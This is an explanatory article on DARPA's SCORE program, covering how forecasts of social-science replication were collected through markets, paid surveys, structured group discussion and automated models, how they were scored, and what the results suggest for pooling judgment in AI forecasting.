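# Lessons from DARPA's SCORE program for aggregating judgment and forecasting AI

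## What SCORE asked forecasters to predict and how their answers were scored

Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) was a research program on the reliability of published social science. The US Department of Defense funded it through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). People and automated systems estimated the probability that each of thousands of published findings would hold up if tested again on new data. Other researchers then ran that test on a small share of the findings. The forecasting ran from 2019 to 2022, and the main results came out in April 2026.

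SCORE is of interest outside social science because it applied prediction markets, paid surveys, structured group discussion and automated models to the same kind of question. People who forecast the progress and risks of artificial intelligence use much the same methods to pool judgment, often on questions that will not resolve for years.

### Why DARPA wanted confidence scores

By the late 2010s, social scientists knew that many published results did not replicate. In the best-known case, recounted in The New York Times's (2026) coverage of SCORE, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result only 39 percent of the time. But repeating a study can take months and a lot of money, and nobody can do it for a whole literature. In the original description of the program, *Systematizing confidence in open research and evidence (SCORE)*,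 Alipourfard, Arendt and colleagues (2021) argued that quick and accurate credibility scores would show researchers where to spend that effort.

Nosek told the Association for Psychological Science (2026) that he thought DARPA funded SCORE because understanding the social and behavioral sciences mattered to its national security goals, though he added that he did not speak for the agency. Adam Russell, then at DARPA, wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict how much to trust a study. Training and checking such a system would take far more replication data than anyone had.

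Several teams divided the work, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026). The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, drew the sample of claims and coordinated the replications. Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the contractor Amentum, ran surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, had small groups discuss each claim. Three more teams, at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies, built automated systems. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) found that these systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest. In all, 865 researchers took part.

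The claims came from 3,900 papers that 62 journals published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics and psychology to criminology and education. Each claim was a single positive finding supported by a statistical test. In phase 1, from February 2019 to November 2020, both human teams forecast 3,000 claims. In phase 2, which lasted until May 2022, repliCATS assessed another 900, according to *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023).

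### The question and the outcomes

Forecasters gave the probability that a claim would replicate successfully. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, defined success as a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05) in the same direction as the original. This threshold means that, if there were no effect, results at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than one time in twenty. Researchers could test a claim by collecting new data with the original procedure or by running the original analysis on a similar but independent existing dataset.

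Researchers use "replication" to mean different things, so the repliCATS team put the program's definition of success on its platform and asked participants to write down how they had interpreted the terms. Fraser and colleagues still thought it difficult or impossible to remove every difference in interpretation.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes for 274 claims from 164 papers. Of the claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, 24 gave a significant result that contradicted the original pattern, and 98 showed no significant effect.

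The teams tested one claim from most papers and several from some. If every paper counts once, so that three claims from the same paper count for a third each, the success rate falls to 49.3%. The choice of counting method can change how accurate a forecaster looks. Before the claim-by-claim forecasts began, Gordon and colleagues asked 226 people what share of SCORE's claims would replicate. The average answer was 49%, which nearly matches the rate by paper but is six points below the rate by claim.

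The replications also found much weaker effects. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Some of this drop is due to the program selecting only positive results, which over-represent studies whose estimates were high by chance.

A replication can fail even if the original claim is true. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but a lower chance of detecting a real effect less than half that size. A replication may also fail because it differs from the original study in a way that nobody noticed. A forecaster who put 90% on a claim that then failed to replicate may therefore have been right about the claim, but is scored only on the result of the replication.

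### Thirteen definitions of success

Researchers most often count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success, each to as many papers as its assumptions allowed, and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Five of these definitions show why the rates vary so much.

| Definition | The replication succeeds if | Papers that replicated |
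|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the old and new results, pooled, show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | the new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Significance and direction (SCORE's forecast question) | the new effect is significant and matches the original pattern | 49.3% |
| New effect in old interval | the new estimate falls inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% |
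| Old effect in new interval | the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

The meta-analytic rule is generous because it counts the original evidence again, which the program had selected for being positive. The interval rules are strict in a way that can seem odd. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25 and a very large replication finds 0.15, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.18. The replication clearly finds an effect and succeeds under SCORE's rule, but it fails under the last rule in the table because 0.25 lies outside the interval. A replication that found a much *larger* effect than the original would also fail.

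None of the thirteen is generally accepted as the right one. When the program's replication teams and coordinators gave their own verdict without an explicit rule, they almost always agreed with SCORE's choice, the significance test. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, which a market needs in order to pay out.

A forecast means little without a resolution rule, which is what forecasters call the rule that settles a question. Two people can expect identical data and still disagree about whether a finding will hold up, if they have different rules in mind. Someone who had given every paper a 60% chance of holding up would have been about 11 points too high by SCORE's rule and about 15 points too low by the meta-analytic one, on the same underlying studies.

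Credibility can also mean more than replicability. SCORE teams checked papers for reproducibility, which means that the same analysis of the same data gives the published number, and for robustness, which means that other reasonable analyses of those data agree. Of 143 papers that researchers could test for reproducibility, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. To test robustness, at least five analysts reanalyzed the data for each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave a result within a narrow band around the original, though 74% reached the same conclusion.

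Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, combined the evidence from across the program and found that how well a paper did on one check was only weakly related to how well it did on the others. A high forecast of replication is therefore poor evidence that a paper is sound in other respects. In an extreme case described by Fraser and colleagues, a study's outcome measure is bound up with its supposed cause, so the result will recur whenever the procedure is repeated, even though the study is a bad test of its hypothesis.

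### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is one of several ways to grade a forecast once a claim has replicated or failed. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time.

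Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of success is *q* and reports *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so reporting *q* gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20.

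Without the squaring, forecasters who wanted to win would have a reason to exaggerate. If the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1.

Two other measures appear throughout the work on replication. Classification accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, excluding forecasts of exactly 50%. It is easy to understand, but it treats 51% and 99% as the same prediction. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

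If four claims receive forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first and third replicate, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, which average to a Brier score of 0.225. Three of the four forecasts are on the correct side of 50%, so classification accuracy is 75%. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs, and the success has the higher forecast in three of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.8), so the AUC is 0.75.

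If every forecast is halved, the order is unchanged and the AUC stays at 0.75. But every forecast is now below 50%, so classification accuracy drops to 50%, and the Brier score worsens to about 0.244. Halving the forecasts has worsened their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims an 80% chance of replicating, about 80% of them do.

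Forecasters can be poorly calibrated simply because they rely on an outdated replication rate. After SCORE, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* described a forecasting contest whose entrants had seen the outcomes of earlier rounds. They may have relied on a replication rate from those rounds that was about ten percentage points higher than the rate among the new claims.

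The formula's *q*(1 − *q*) term is large for uncertain claims and small for near-certain ones, so a set of easy questions gives everybody a low Brier score. We can learn little from comparing two projects' Brier scores unless their questions were about equally hard.

### Thirty-seven replications

All these measures need outcomes, which were scarce. The 2020 plan was to test about 5% of the claims. The teams came close, running replications of claims from 164 of 3,900 papers, or about 4%.

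In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compared two human methods, Replication Markets and repliCATS. They checked the teams' forecasts against only 37 replications, which covered about 1% of the 3,000 papers in the comparison. Both teams did clearly better than guessing.

Mody and colleagues describe the 37 as a subset of "independent, high-power" studies, but neither condition obviously excludes so many. Tyner and colleagues had already set aside 27 replications that mixed new data with the original data, so the 274 claims don't include them. Most of the replications also had high power, with 86% having at least a 75% chance of detecting the original effect. A stricter power threshold would exclude more, especially among replications that used existing datasets, whose median chance of detecting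 an effect three-quarters of the original size was 83.7%.

Delay is the best-documented part of the background. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a member of the Replication Markets team, reported that COVID-19 restrictions had pushed completion of the replications to 2022. That would explain a small early test better than a small one in 2026, by which time other projects were using many more SCORE outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a system trained on 89 outcomes and tested on 30 more, and the first two rounds of the Center for Open Science contest used 132 and 130. A shortage of finished replications is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, and the reason for stopping at 37 remains unclear.

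Having only 37 outcomes limits what anyone can conclude. Each claim accounts for 2.7 percentage points of classification accuracy, so a five-point gap between two methods is a difference of about two claims. A method that is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 85% on a set this size. Calibration is even harder to judge, because sorting 37 forecasts into five probability bands leaves seven or eight in each.

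The tested claims were also not a random sample of the forecast claims. The Center for Open Science started with random samples, but a replication could go ahead only if a willing team had the skills, money and time to do it. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of the completed replications, while education's share fell from 11% to 8%. Tyner and colleagues saw plausible reasons for expensive studies to replicate more often than cheap ones, less often, or about equally often. Forecasters' accuracy on the tested claims may therefore differ from their accuracy on studies that no team could replicate.

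## Markets, paid surveys and structured discussion

Both human teams had to collect forecasts on 3,000 claims, knowing that researchers would test only a few of them. This made it hard to reward good forecasters, or even to identify them. Replication Markets tried to solve the problem with carefully designed payments. The repliCATS team paid its participants little or nothing and focused on how small groups talked through each claim.

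### Trading against a formula

Replication Markets ran monthly rounds of up to 300 claims. In each round, people answered surveys on their own for the first week and traded for the next two (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*).

In the markets, people traded contracts that paid out only if a claim replicated. If a contract that pays one point costs 0.60, anyone who thinks the chance of replication is above 60% should buy, which raises the price, and anyone who thinks it is lower should sell. The price at which trading settles can then serve as the crowd's estimate of that chance.

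On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. A buyer interested in one obscure claim out of hundreds might wait a long time for one, so the team used an automated market maker, a program that takes the other side of every trade. It set prices with a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought a net *s* contracts from the program, the price is

*p* = 2^(*s*/*b*) / (2^(*s*/*b*) + 1)

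The constant *b* determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. Gordon and colleagues set it to 100 for the first round in August 2019 and gave each participant 100 points to trade with.

With these settings, a trader who moves the price of a yes-or-no contract from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 48.5 points if the claim replicates and loses 73.7, most of the starting budget, if it fails. The move takes 122.2 contracts. Because the price climbs as the trader buys, they cost 73.7 points in total, or about 0.60 each. Each contract pays one point if the claim replicates and nothing if it fails.

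As with the Brier score, traders do best on average by reporting what they believe, which here means moving the price to that probability. If the price starts at 0.5, someone who believes the chance is 70% gains an average of 11.9 points by moving it to 0.7, but only 8.8 by stopping at 0.6 and 7.8 by going on to 0.8. The organizers fund these gains and can lose at most 100 points in a market that opens at 0.5.

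A market also needs many trades to reach a good price. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the markets from four earlier replication projects and found that 90% of the eventual improvement in accuracy came within the first 69 trades on a claim. Replication Markets had about 150 active participants after its first two rounds of claims. For each of 300 claims to get 69 trades in two weeks, each participant would have had to make about 138 trades, so trading on most SCORE claims was probably thin. A thinly traded price stays close to its opening value, which in SCORE's claim markets came from a simple rule based on the original p-values.

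### Bets on claims that nobody will test

In *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) told prospective forecasters that an independent team would randomly choose about 200 of the 3,000 claims for testing. A bet on any one claim therefore had about a one in fifteen chance of paying out.

Liu and colleagues saw that this could distort the forecasts. Traders who think they can guess which claims researchers will test have an incentive to study those and ignore the rest. If cheap online experiments seem the most likely to be tested, traders may not read a twenty-year panel study. If the organizers use prices to decide which claims to test, a trader with a large stake in one claim could also manipulate its price to get it selected.

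A decision market is designed to fix both problems. It gives every claim some chance of selection and divides the payout by that chance. If a claim has a 5% chance, a winning contract pays 20 points instead of one, so the average payout is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, just as if the test were certain. A trader who doubles the claim's chance of selection also halves the payout, so gains nothing on average. The drawback is that a bet on a claim with a low chance of selection usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot.

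SCORE chose its claims by random sampling, so prices had no influence on the choice. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study outside the program that did use prices to choose what to replicate. In it, 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments from one journal. The traders knew that the research team would replicate the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the 17 in between. A correct contract paid one token for the 24 experiments chosen by price and 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 tokens for the 2 chosen at random.

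Of the 12 studies with the highest market prices, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest (33%). The traders had expected 87% and 30%. With so few studies, the difference could still be luck (p = 0.036), and Holzmeister and colleagues, who had set a stricter significance threshold in advance, call it only "suggestive evidence". They had expected a stronger link between prices and outcomes because they had picked the studies on which the market was most confident.

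### Paying for survey answers before the results are in

Even for claims that researchers did test, results would take a year or more to arrive, and the Replication Markets team worried that participants would lose interest. It therefore used a method called surrogate scoring to award survey prizes every month, before anyone knew any outcomes.

Surrogate scoring compares a forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, which the organizers build from other people's forecasts, and then corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. Let *e*₀ be the chance that the stand-in shows success when the claim would really fail, and *e*₁ the chance that it shows failure when the claim would really replicate. Write *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) for the Brier scores that a forecast *p* would get after a success and after a failure. The surrogate score is then

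[(1 − *e*₀) × *S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁ × *S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if the stand-in shows success, and

[(1 − *e*₁) × *S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀ × *S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁) if it shows failure.

Suppose both error rates are 0.2 and someone gives a claim a 0.8 chance of replicating. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. The surrogate score is (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.16 if the stand-in shows success and (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.84 if it shows failure. If the claim would replicate, the stand-in shows success 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, which is the true Brier score. If the claim would fail, the weights swap and the average is 0.64, again the true score.

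Without the correction, comparing forecasts with the stand-in would reward forecasters for understating their confidence. A forecaster who believes the chance of replication is 80% would expect the stand-in to show success only 68% of the time, and so would do best to report 68%.

The organizers still need the error rates. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to estimate them from patterns of agreement. Their method uses how often one forecaster predicts success, how often two forecasters both predict it for the same question, and how often three do. If forecasters agree more than they would by chance, and they make their mistakes independently, the extra agreement must come from their predictions tracking the truth. Independence is a strong assumption for research claims. If most forecasters trust the same famous journals, they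 will agree even where they are all wrong, and the method will treat their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

Using the method also requires knowing whether more than half of the claims are true. Otherwise it can't distinguish a crowd that is mostly right about a set with 60% true claims from one that is mostly wrong about a set with 40% true claims. SCORE's replication rate was close to half, which makes this harder to determine in advance. At exactly half, Liu and Chen's equations have no unique solution.

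Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, conceded that surveys paid by surrogate scoring could in principle reward people for guessing what others will say. The economist John Maynard Keynes had compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest of this kind, in which readers win by choosing the faces other readers will choose. But Twardy pointed out that survey participants were trying to match the best estimate an algorithm could extract from everybody's independent answers. He said that fooling the algorithm would in theory take a lot of coordination, and he thought the truth was probably a good bet.

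That reply is fair as long as forecasters cannot tell where the others will go wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim in a prestigious journal a 10% chance but is sure that the stand-in will show success. With error rates of 0.2, the honest forecast would score 1.08 and a false forecast of 90% would score −0.26. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do much better by lying.

In its eighth round, the team discovered that an organized attack was behind about a third of its surveys. According to Twardy, the attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though its effect would have been smaller than the team had feared.

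Luck probably influenced the prizes more than cheating did. Liu and colleagues divided each month's claims into 30 batches and rewarded the top scorers in each, so a round of 300 claims had about ten per batch. For someone who forecasts 80% or 20% on every claim, scoring against a stand-in for the true outcome with 20% error rates would typically shift the average score over ten claims by about 0.13. That is roughly twice the gap between a good Brier score of 0.19 and the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Prizes for rank also encourage bold forecasts, because a forecaster needs an unusually good score to win and loses nothing extra by coming last. Still, the prizes achieved the team's main aim of bringing people back, as participation rose after the team began awarding them.

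There is better evidence that surrogate scores can identify good forecasters over a longer run. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) ranked forecasters by surrogate scores and four similar measures on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they combined only the forecasts of the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more. This was more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts.

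### Private estimates and group discussion

The repliCATS team used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a question over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Groups usually have four to seven members and a facilitator.

Each participant first read the claim and the paper and privately estimated the chance of replication. They then saw everyone's estimates and reasons and could question them. After the discussion, each gave a second private estimate, and the team combined the second estimates with a formula. Workshop groups took just under 30 minutes per claim on average. Online groups whose members lived in distant time zones had to exchange written comments over several days, so they got less of the discussion that the protocol depends on.

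Each time, the team asked participants for a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. Naming plausible low and high figures should, in theory, make people think of reasons they could be wrong before they settle on an answer. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this ordering is mixed. The bounds also help gauge confidence, since a narrow range suggests that a participant feels confident.

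Participants never had to agree. In a group that must reach a consensus, a senior or stubborn member can sway the others, and people may give in just to end the meeting. When a formula combines individual judgments instead, people can still learn from each other, for example that a sample was tiny, and each can decide how much that matters. The formula also gives the process a fixed end.

A plain average of forecasts tends to be too close to 50%, because each forecaster has only some of the evidence and so hedges. Wang and colleagues used a common remedy, which is to average the forecasts' log odds and double the result. If everyone says 70%, the odds are 7 to 3. Doubling the log odds squares the odds to 49 to 9, so the group forecast becomes 84%. This works well when people have different information, but badly when they all rely on the same fact.

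The repliCATS team also tried formulas that gave more weight to people who offered a wider range of reasons, changed their minds after discussion, gave narrower bounds or knew more about the topic. Other formulas used features of the paper itself, such as sample size. The team's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains group forecasts from 38 methods, and 37 replications were later available to compare them.

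In a 2019 pilot, five groups of five people each assessed the same 25 claims from earlier replication projects. Their combined judgments classified 84% of the claims correctly (21 of 25), with an AUC of 0.94. The pilot shows that the process can work, but these figures are almost certainly too high to expect elsewhere. The outcomes were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants knew them. Most participants were also psychologists judging psychology papers. And the pilot combined 25 people's judgments on every claim, whereas in SCORE the team could not recruit enough people to have several groups assess each one.

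### How the methods compare

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, the direct comparison of the two teams, found lower accuracy. On 37 replications, both teams had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets classified 73% of the claims correctly (range 68–76%), and repliCATS classified 68% correctly (range 59–78%).

The gap is two claims, 27 correct answers against 25. The ranges probably reflect the different ways each team could turn the same raw answers into forecasts. The repliCATS range runs from 22 to 29 correct answers, which is much wider than the gap between the teams. If each team could choose its best result in hindsight, repliCATS would win 29 to 28.

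The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the method, because the teams had different participants and paid them differently, and Replication Markets used both surveys and trading. Mody and colleagues conclude that both approaches can produce informative forecasts, with trade-offs between scale and accuracy.

Studies outside SCORE test markets against surveys more cleanly, because the same people took part in both. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added a set of classic findings from social psychology and decision-making research. In the table, a higher correlation with the outcomes and a lower average error indicate better forecasts.

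| Study | Replications | Correlation: market | Correlation: survey | Average error: market | Average error: survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues (four projects pooled) | 103 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Markets usually beat surveys by a small margin. In the pooled data, markets classified 73% of the findings correctly (75 of 103) and surveys 66% (68 of 103), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). On the 28 classic findings, each method got 18 right. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and the correlation between prices and outcomes varied widely, from 0.08 in their first set of markets to 0.56 in the second.

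The market's clearest advantage is in average error, the gap between forecast and outcome. Part of that advantage comes from the measure itself, because it rewards exaggeration and market prices tend to be more extreme than survey averages. On the Brier score, Holzmeister and colleagues found 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found 0.22 and 0.24. Neither difference was statistically significant.

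A simple change to the survey analysis also removes most of the gap in the pooled data. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a yes or no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's average error fell from 0.42 to 0.39, compared with 0.38 for the market. A survey therefore looks like better value, since it costs less and needs no trading platform. However, people in all these studies answered the survey shortly before they traded, so they may have taken more care over it than they would have over a survey alone.

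Markets and surveys also both tend to be too optimistic about replication. In the pooled data, the average market price was 63% and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The market's predictions of failure were right more than 90% of the time, while its predictions of success were right only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the findings that failed to replicate after the market predicted success may have been real effects that the replication was too small to detect.

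Forecasters did better when asked about the overall replication rate. In SCORE's opening round, Gordon and colleagues obtained forecasts of 47% from the market and 49% from the survey, both slightly too low, if anything. Participants may have remembered that about half the findings in earlier replication projects had held up. Even so, a forecast of the overall rate is easy to collect before any outcomes are known, and organizers could use it to lower claim-by-claim forecasts whose average seems too high.

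## Experts, beginners and machines as forecasters

Most of the forecasters in these studies were researchers or graduate students, whose time is scarce. If undergraduates, a simple formula or a computer program could forecast replications as well, organizers could assess far more claims for the same money.

### Does experience help?

The most direct test is *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 claims from papers posted online in spring 2020, before peer review. SCORE teams ran replications of 35 of the claims, and 29 of those replications were large enough to count. Using the IDEA protocol, 98 experienced participants and 88 beginners forecast whether the claims would replicate, both before and after discussion.

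The "experienced" participants were experienced at judging social science in general, and most were graduate students. On average, the experienced group had published eight papers and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practices. The beginners, who were undergraduates at one US university, scored 6.6. Probably few people in either group knew much about the topics studied, which ranged from COVID-19 humor in Italy to the severity of the disease among older Mexican adults. The study therefore compares trained readers with untrained ones and doesn't show how much specialist knowledge would help.

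After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and the beginners 69%. Marcoci and colleagues had predicted the opposite. However, the average gap between forecast and outcome was almost the same for experienced participants (0.43) and beginners (0.42). The difference in classification accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.034), and it stopped being significant when the team dropped the five weakest replications. When the team pooled the forecasts within each discussion group, accuracy was 64% for experienced participants and 66% for beginners.

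None of these scores is impressive. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who answered "yes" to every claim would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners were more optimistic than the experienced participants, which helps when two-thirds of the claims replicate but would hurt if most of them failed. Neither group's forecasts had a statistically significant correlation with the outcomes.

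Discussion moved the beginners' estimates about five percentage points further than those of the experienced participants, and the beginners became more confident. The pooled forecasts of beginner groups rose from 59% to 66% correct, while those of experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that beginners had more to learn from one another, and that experienced participants may have stuck to their usual ways of judging a paper. They call this explanation speculative.

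There is one hint that experience helps, but it rests on only 16 claims, too few to settle the matter. The forecasters' question was about repeating a study with new data, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing datasets instead. On the 16 that collected new data, experienced groups were right 72% of the time and beginner groups 63%.

People with even less training have had mixed results. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people, many of them first-year psychology students, to predict whether each of 27 studies would replicate. Those who read only a short plain-language description were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also saw a measure of how strongly the original data supported the finding, with an explanation in words.

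In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), Wang, Lei and colleagues tested whether laypeople could forecast without those descriptions, which researchers had to write. They paid 405 online workers to read the original abstracts and methods of 89 psychology studies. The workers' average forecast was above 50% for every study, so they were right only about the 40% that replicated. They seem to have read the material, since 92% of their answers gave the correct number of participants. But they gave higher forecasts to papers they found easier to understand, and those papers replicated slightly less often, if anything. Wang, Lei and colleagues suspect that the original text made the studies look more rigorous than a plain summary would have.

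Alvaro de Menard, a pseudonymous blogger, reported spending about 2.5 minutes on each paper in Replication Markets and won 6 of the 10 market rounds. Luck is unlikely to explain six wins against a field of that size. Still, a market rewards profit, and where few people trade, anyone willing to go through hundreds of claims can profit from prices that nobody else has corrected. De Menard also had a lot of practice from skimming thousands of papers.

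Expertise may still matter for forecasting other things, because replication is unusually easy for outsiders to forecast. Useful clues such as the p-value and the sample size appear in the paper itself and mean much the same in every field. Without such clues, experts have struggled too. Marcoci and colleagues point to another DARPA program, which tested whether established theories applied in new settings. Surveys and markets each got only half of its 22 tests right. In cancer biology, experts who had written an average of about 90 papers each forecast the replications of five mouse studies. None of the five replicated, and the experts' predictions about statistical significance were right only 30% of the time. Both studies show that some questions are hard to forecast, but neither compared experts with beginners.

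### What the p-value alone can do

Replication Markets set opening prices using a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the original p-value. The idea is that chance or flexible analysis can easily produce a p-value just under 0.05, but much less easily one under 0.001. The team put the tree's accuracy at about 70%.

The Replication Markets team also forecast the COVID-19 claims, so its opening prices can be compared with what the crowd made of them.

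| Forecast | Share of the 29 claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening market price, from the p-value | 76% |
| Five survey participants with the best surrogate scores, averaged | 76% |
| All survey participants, averaged | 72% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Beginner groups, after discussion | 66% |
| "Will replicate" every time | 66% |
| Experienced groups, after discussion | 64% |

The opening prices predicted 22 claims correctly, and the final prices predicted 20. The difference could easily be chance, but trading clearly did not improve the forecasts much. The final prices were also slightly further from the outcomes on average.

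More elaborate statistical models have done about as well. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a model on features such as the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim was about a single variable or an interaction between two. In a preregistered test, it classified 71% of replications correctly, with an AUC of 0.73. Market forecasts were correct for 73% of the 103 replications that Gordon and colleagues pooled.

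The crowd may have added little because traders mostly used information, such as the p-value, that the opening price already reflected. People should have an advantage where a paper has a flaw that no summary statistic reveals. Either such cases were rare, or traders had too little time and too little money at stake to find them. People would still be useful if journals or funders started to rely on the scores, because authors could easily game a rule based only on p-values.

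### Machines that read the whole paper

The Center for Open Science lists three automated systems in SCORE: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Between them, they used statistical features of papers, databases of linked facts, and analysis of how a paper's text supports its argument, which gave them much more to work with than a p-value.

Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, was a prediction market in which all the traders were bots. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a later version, in which each bot represents one past study with a known replication result. If the study replicated, the bot buys only "will replicate" contracts, and if it failed to replicate, only "will not replicate" contracts. A bot trades only when the new paper is similar enough to its own study on 41 features, including the statistical evidence, the authors,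 the journal and the funding. Whether it buys also depends on the current price. During training, the program copies profitable bots with small random changes and drops the others.

Finished replications were scarce, so the three teams built their systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the overall spread of human judgments modestly well, according to *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*.

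The machines learned from human forecasts, which probably helps explain why they still could not tell which claims would replicate. Suppose people judge 70% of claims correctly, and a machine agrees with them 70% of the time and is equally likely to disagree whether they are right or wrong. The machine will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With a few dozen replications, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

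Some earlier successes with machines also look weaker now. Youyou and colleagues had trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in the training data, which can let a model match a paper to its copy instead of predicting whether its findings will replicate. The model's scores also tracked features with no causal connection to replicability, such as writing style.

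### The public challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone to predict whether research claims would replicate, using any automated method, including large language models. Teams received each claim's text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value, along with hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), all ten teams in the first round did worse than if they had given every claim a 50% chance of replicating.

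| Round | Claims scored | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Top-rated fifth and bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 61% and 29% |

Results were much better in the second round. The organizers had by then released the first round's outcomes as training data, which came from SCORE, as did the new claims. This probably helped, but changes in the teams may also have contributed, since seven of the fifteen were new and returning teams could change their methods. The Center for Open Science has said that scores would need to stay below 0.20 for automated prediction to be a practical way to evaluate research.

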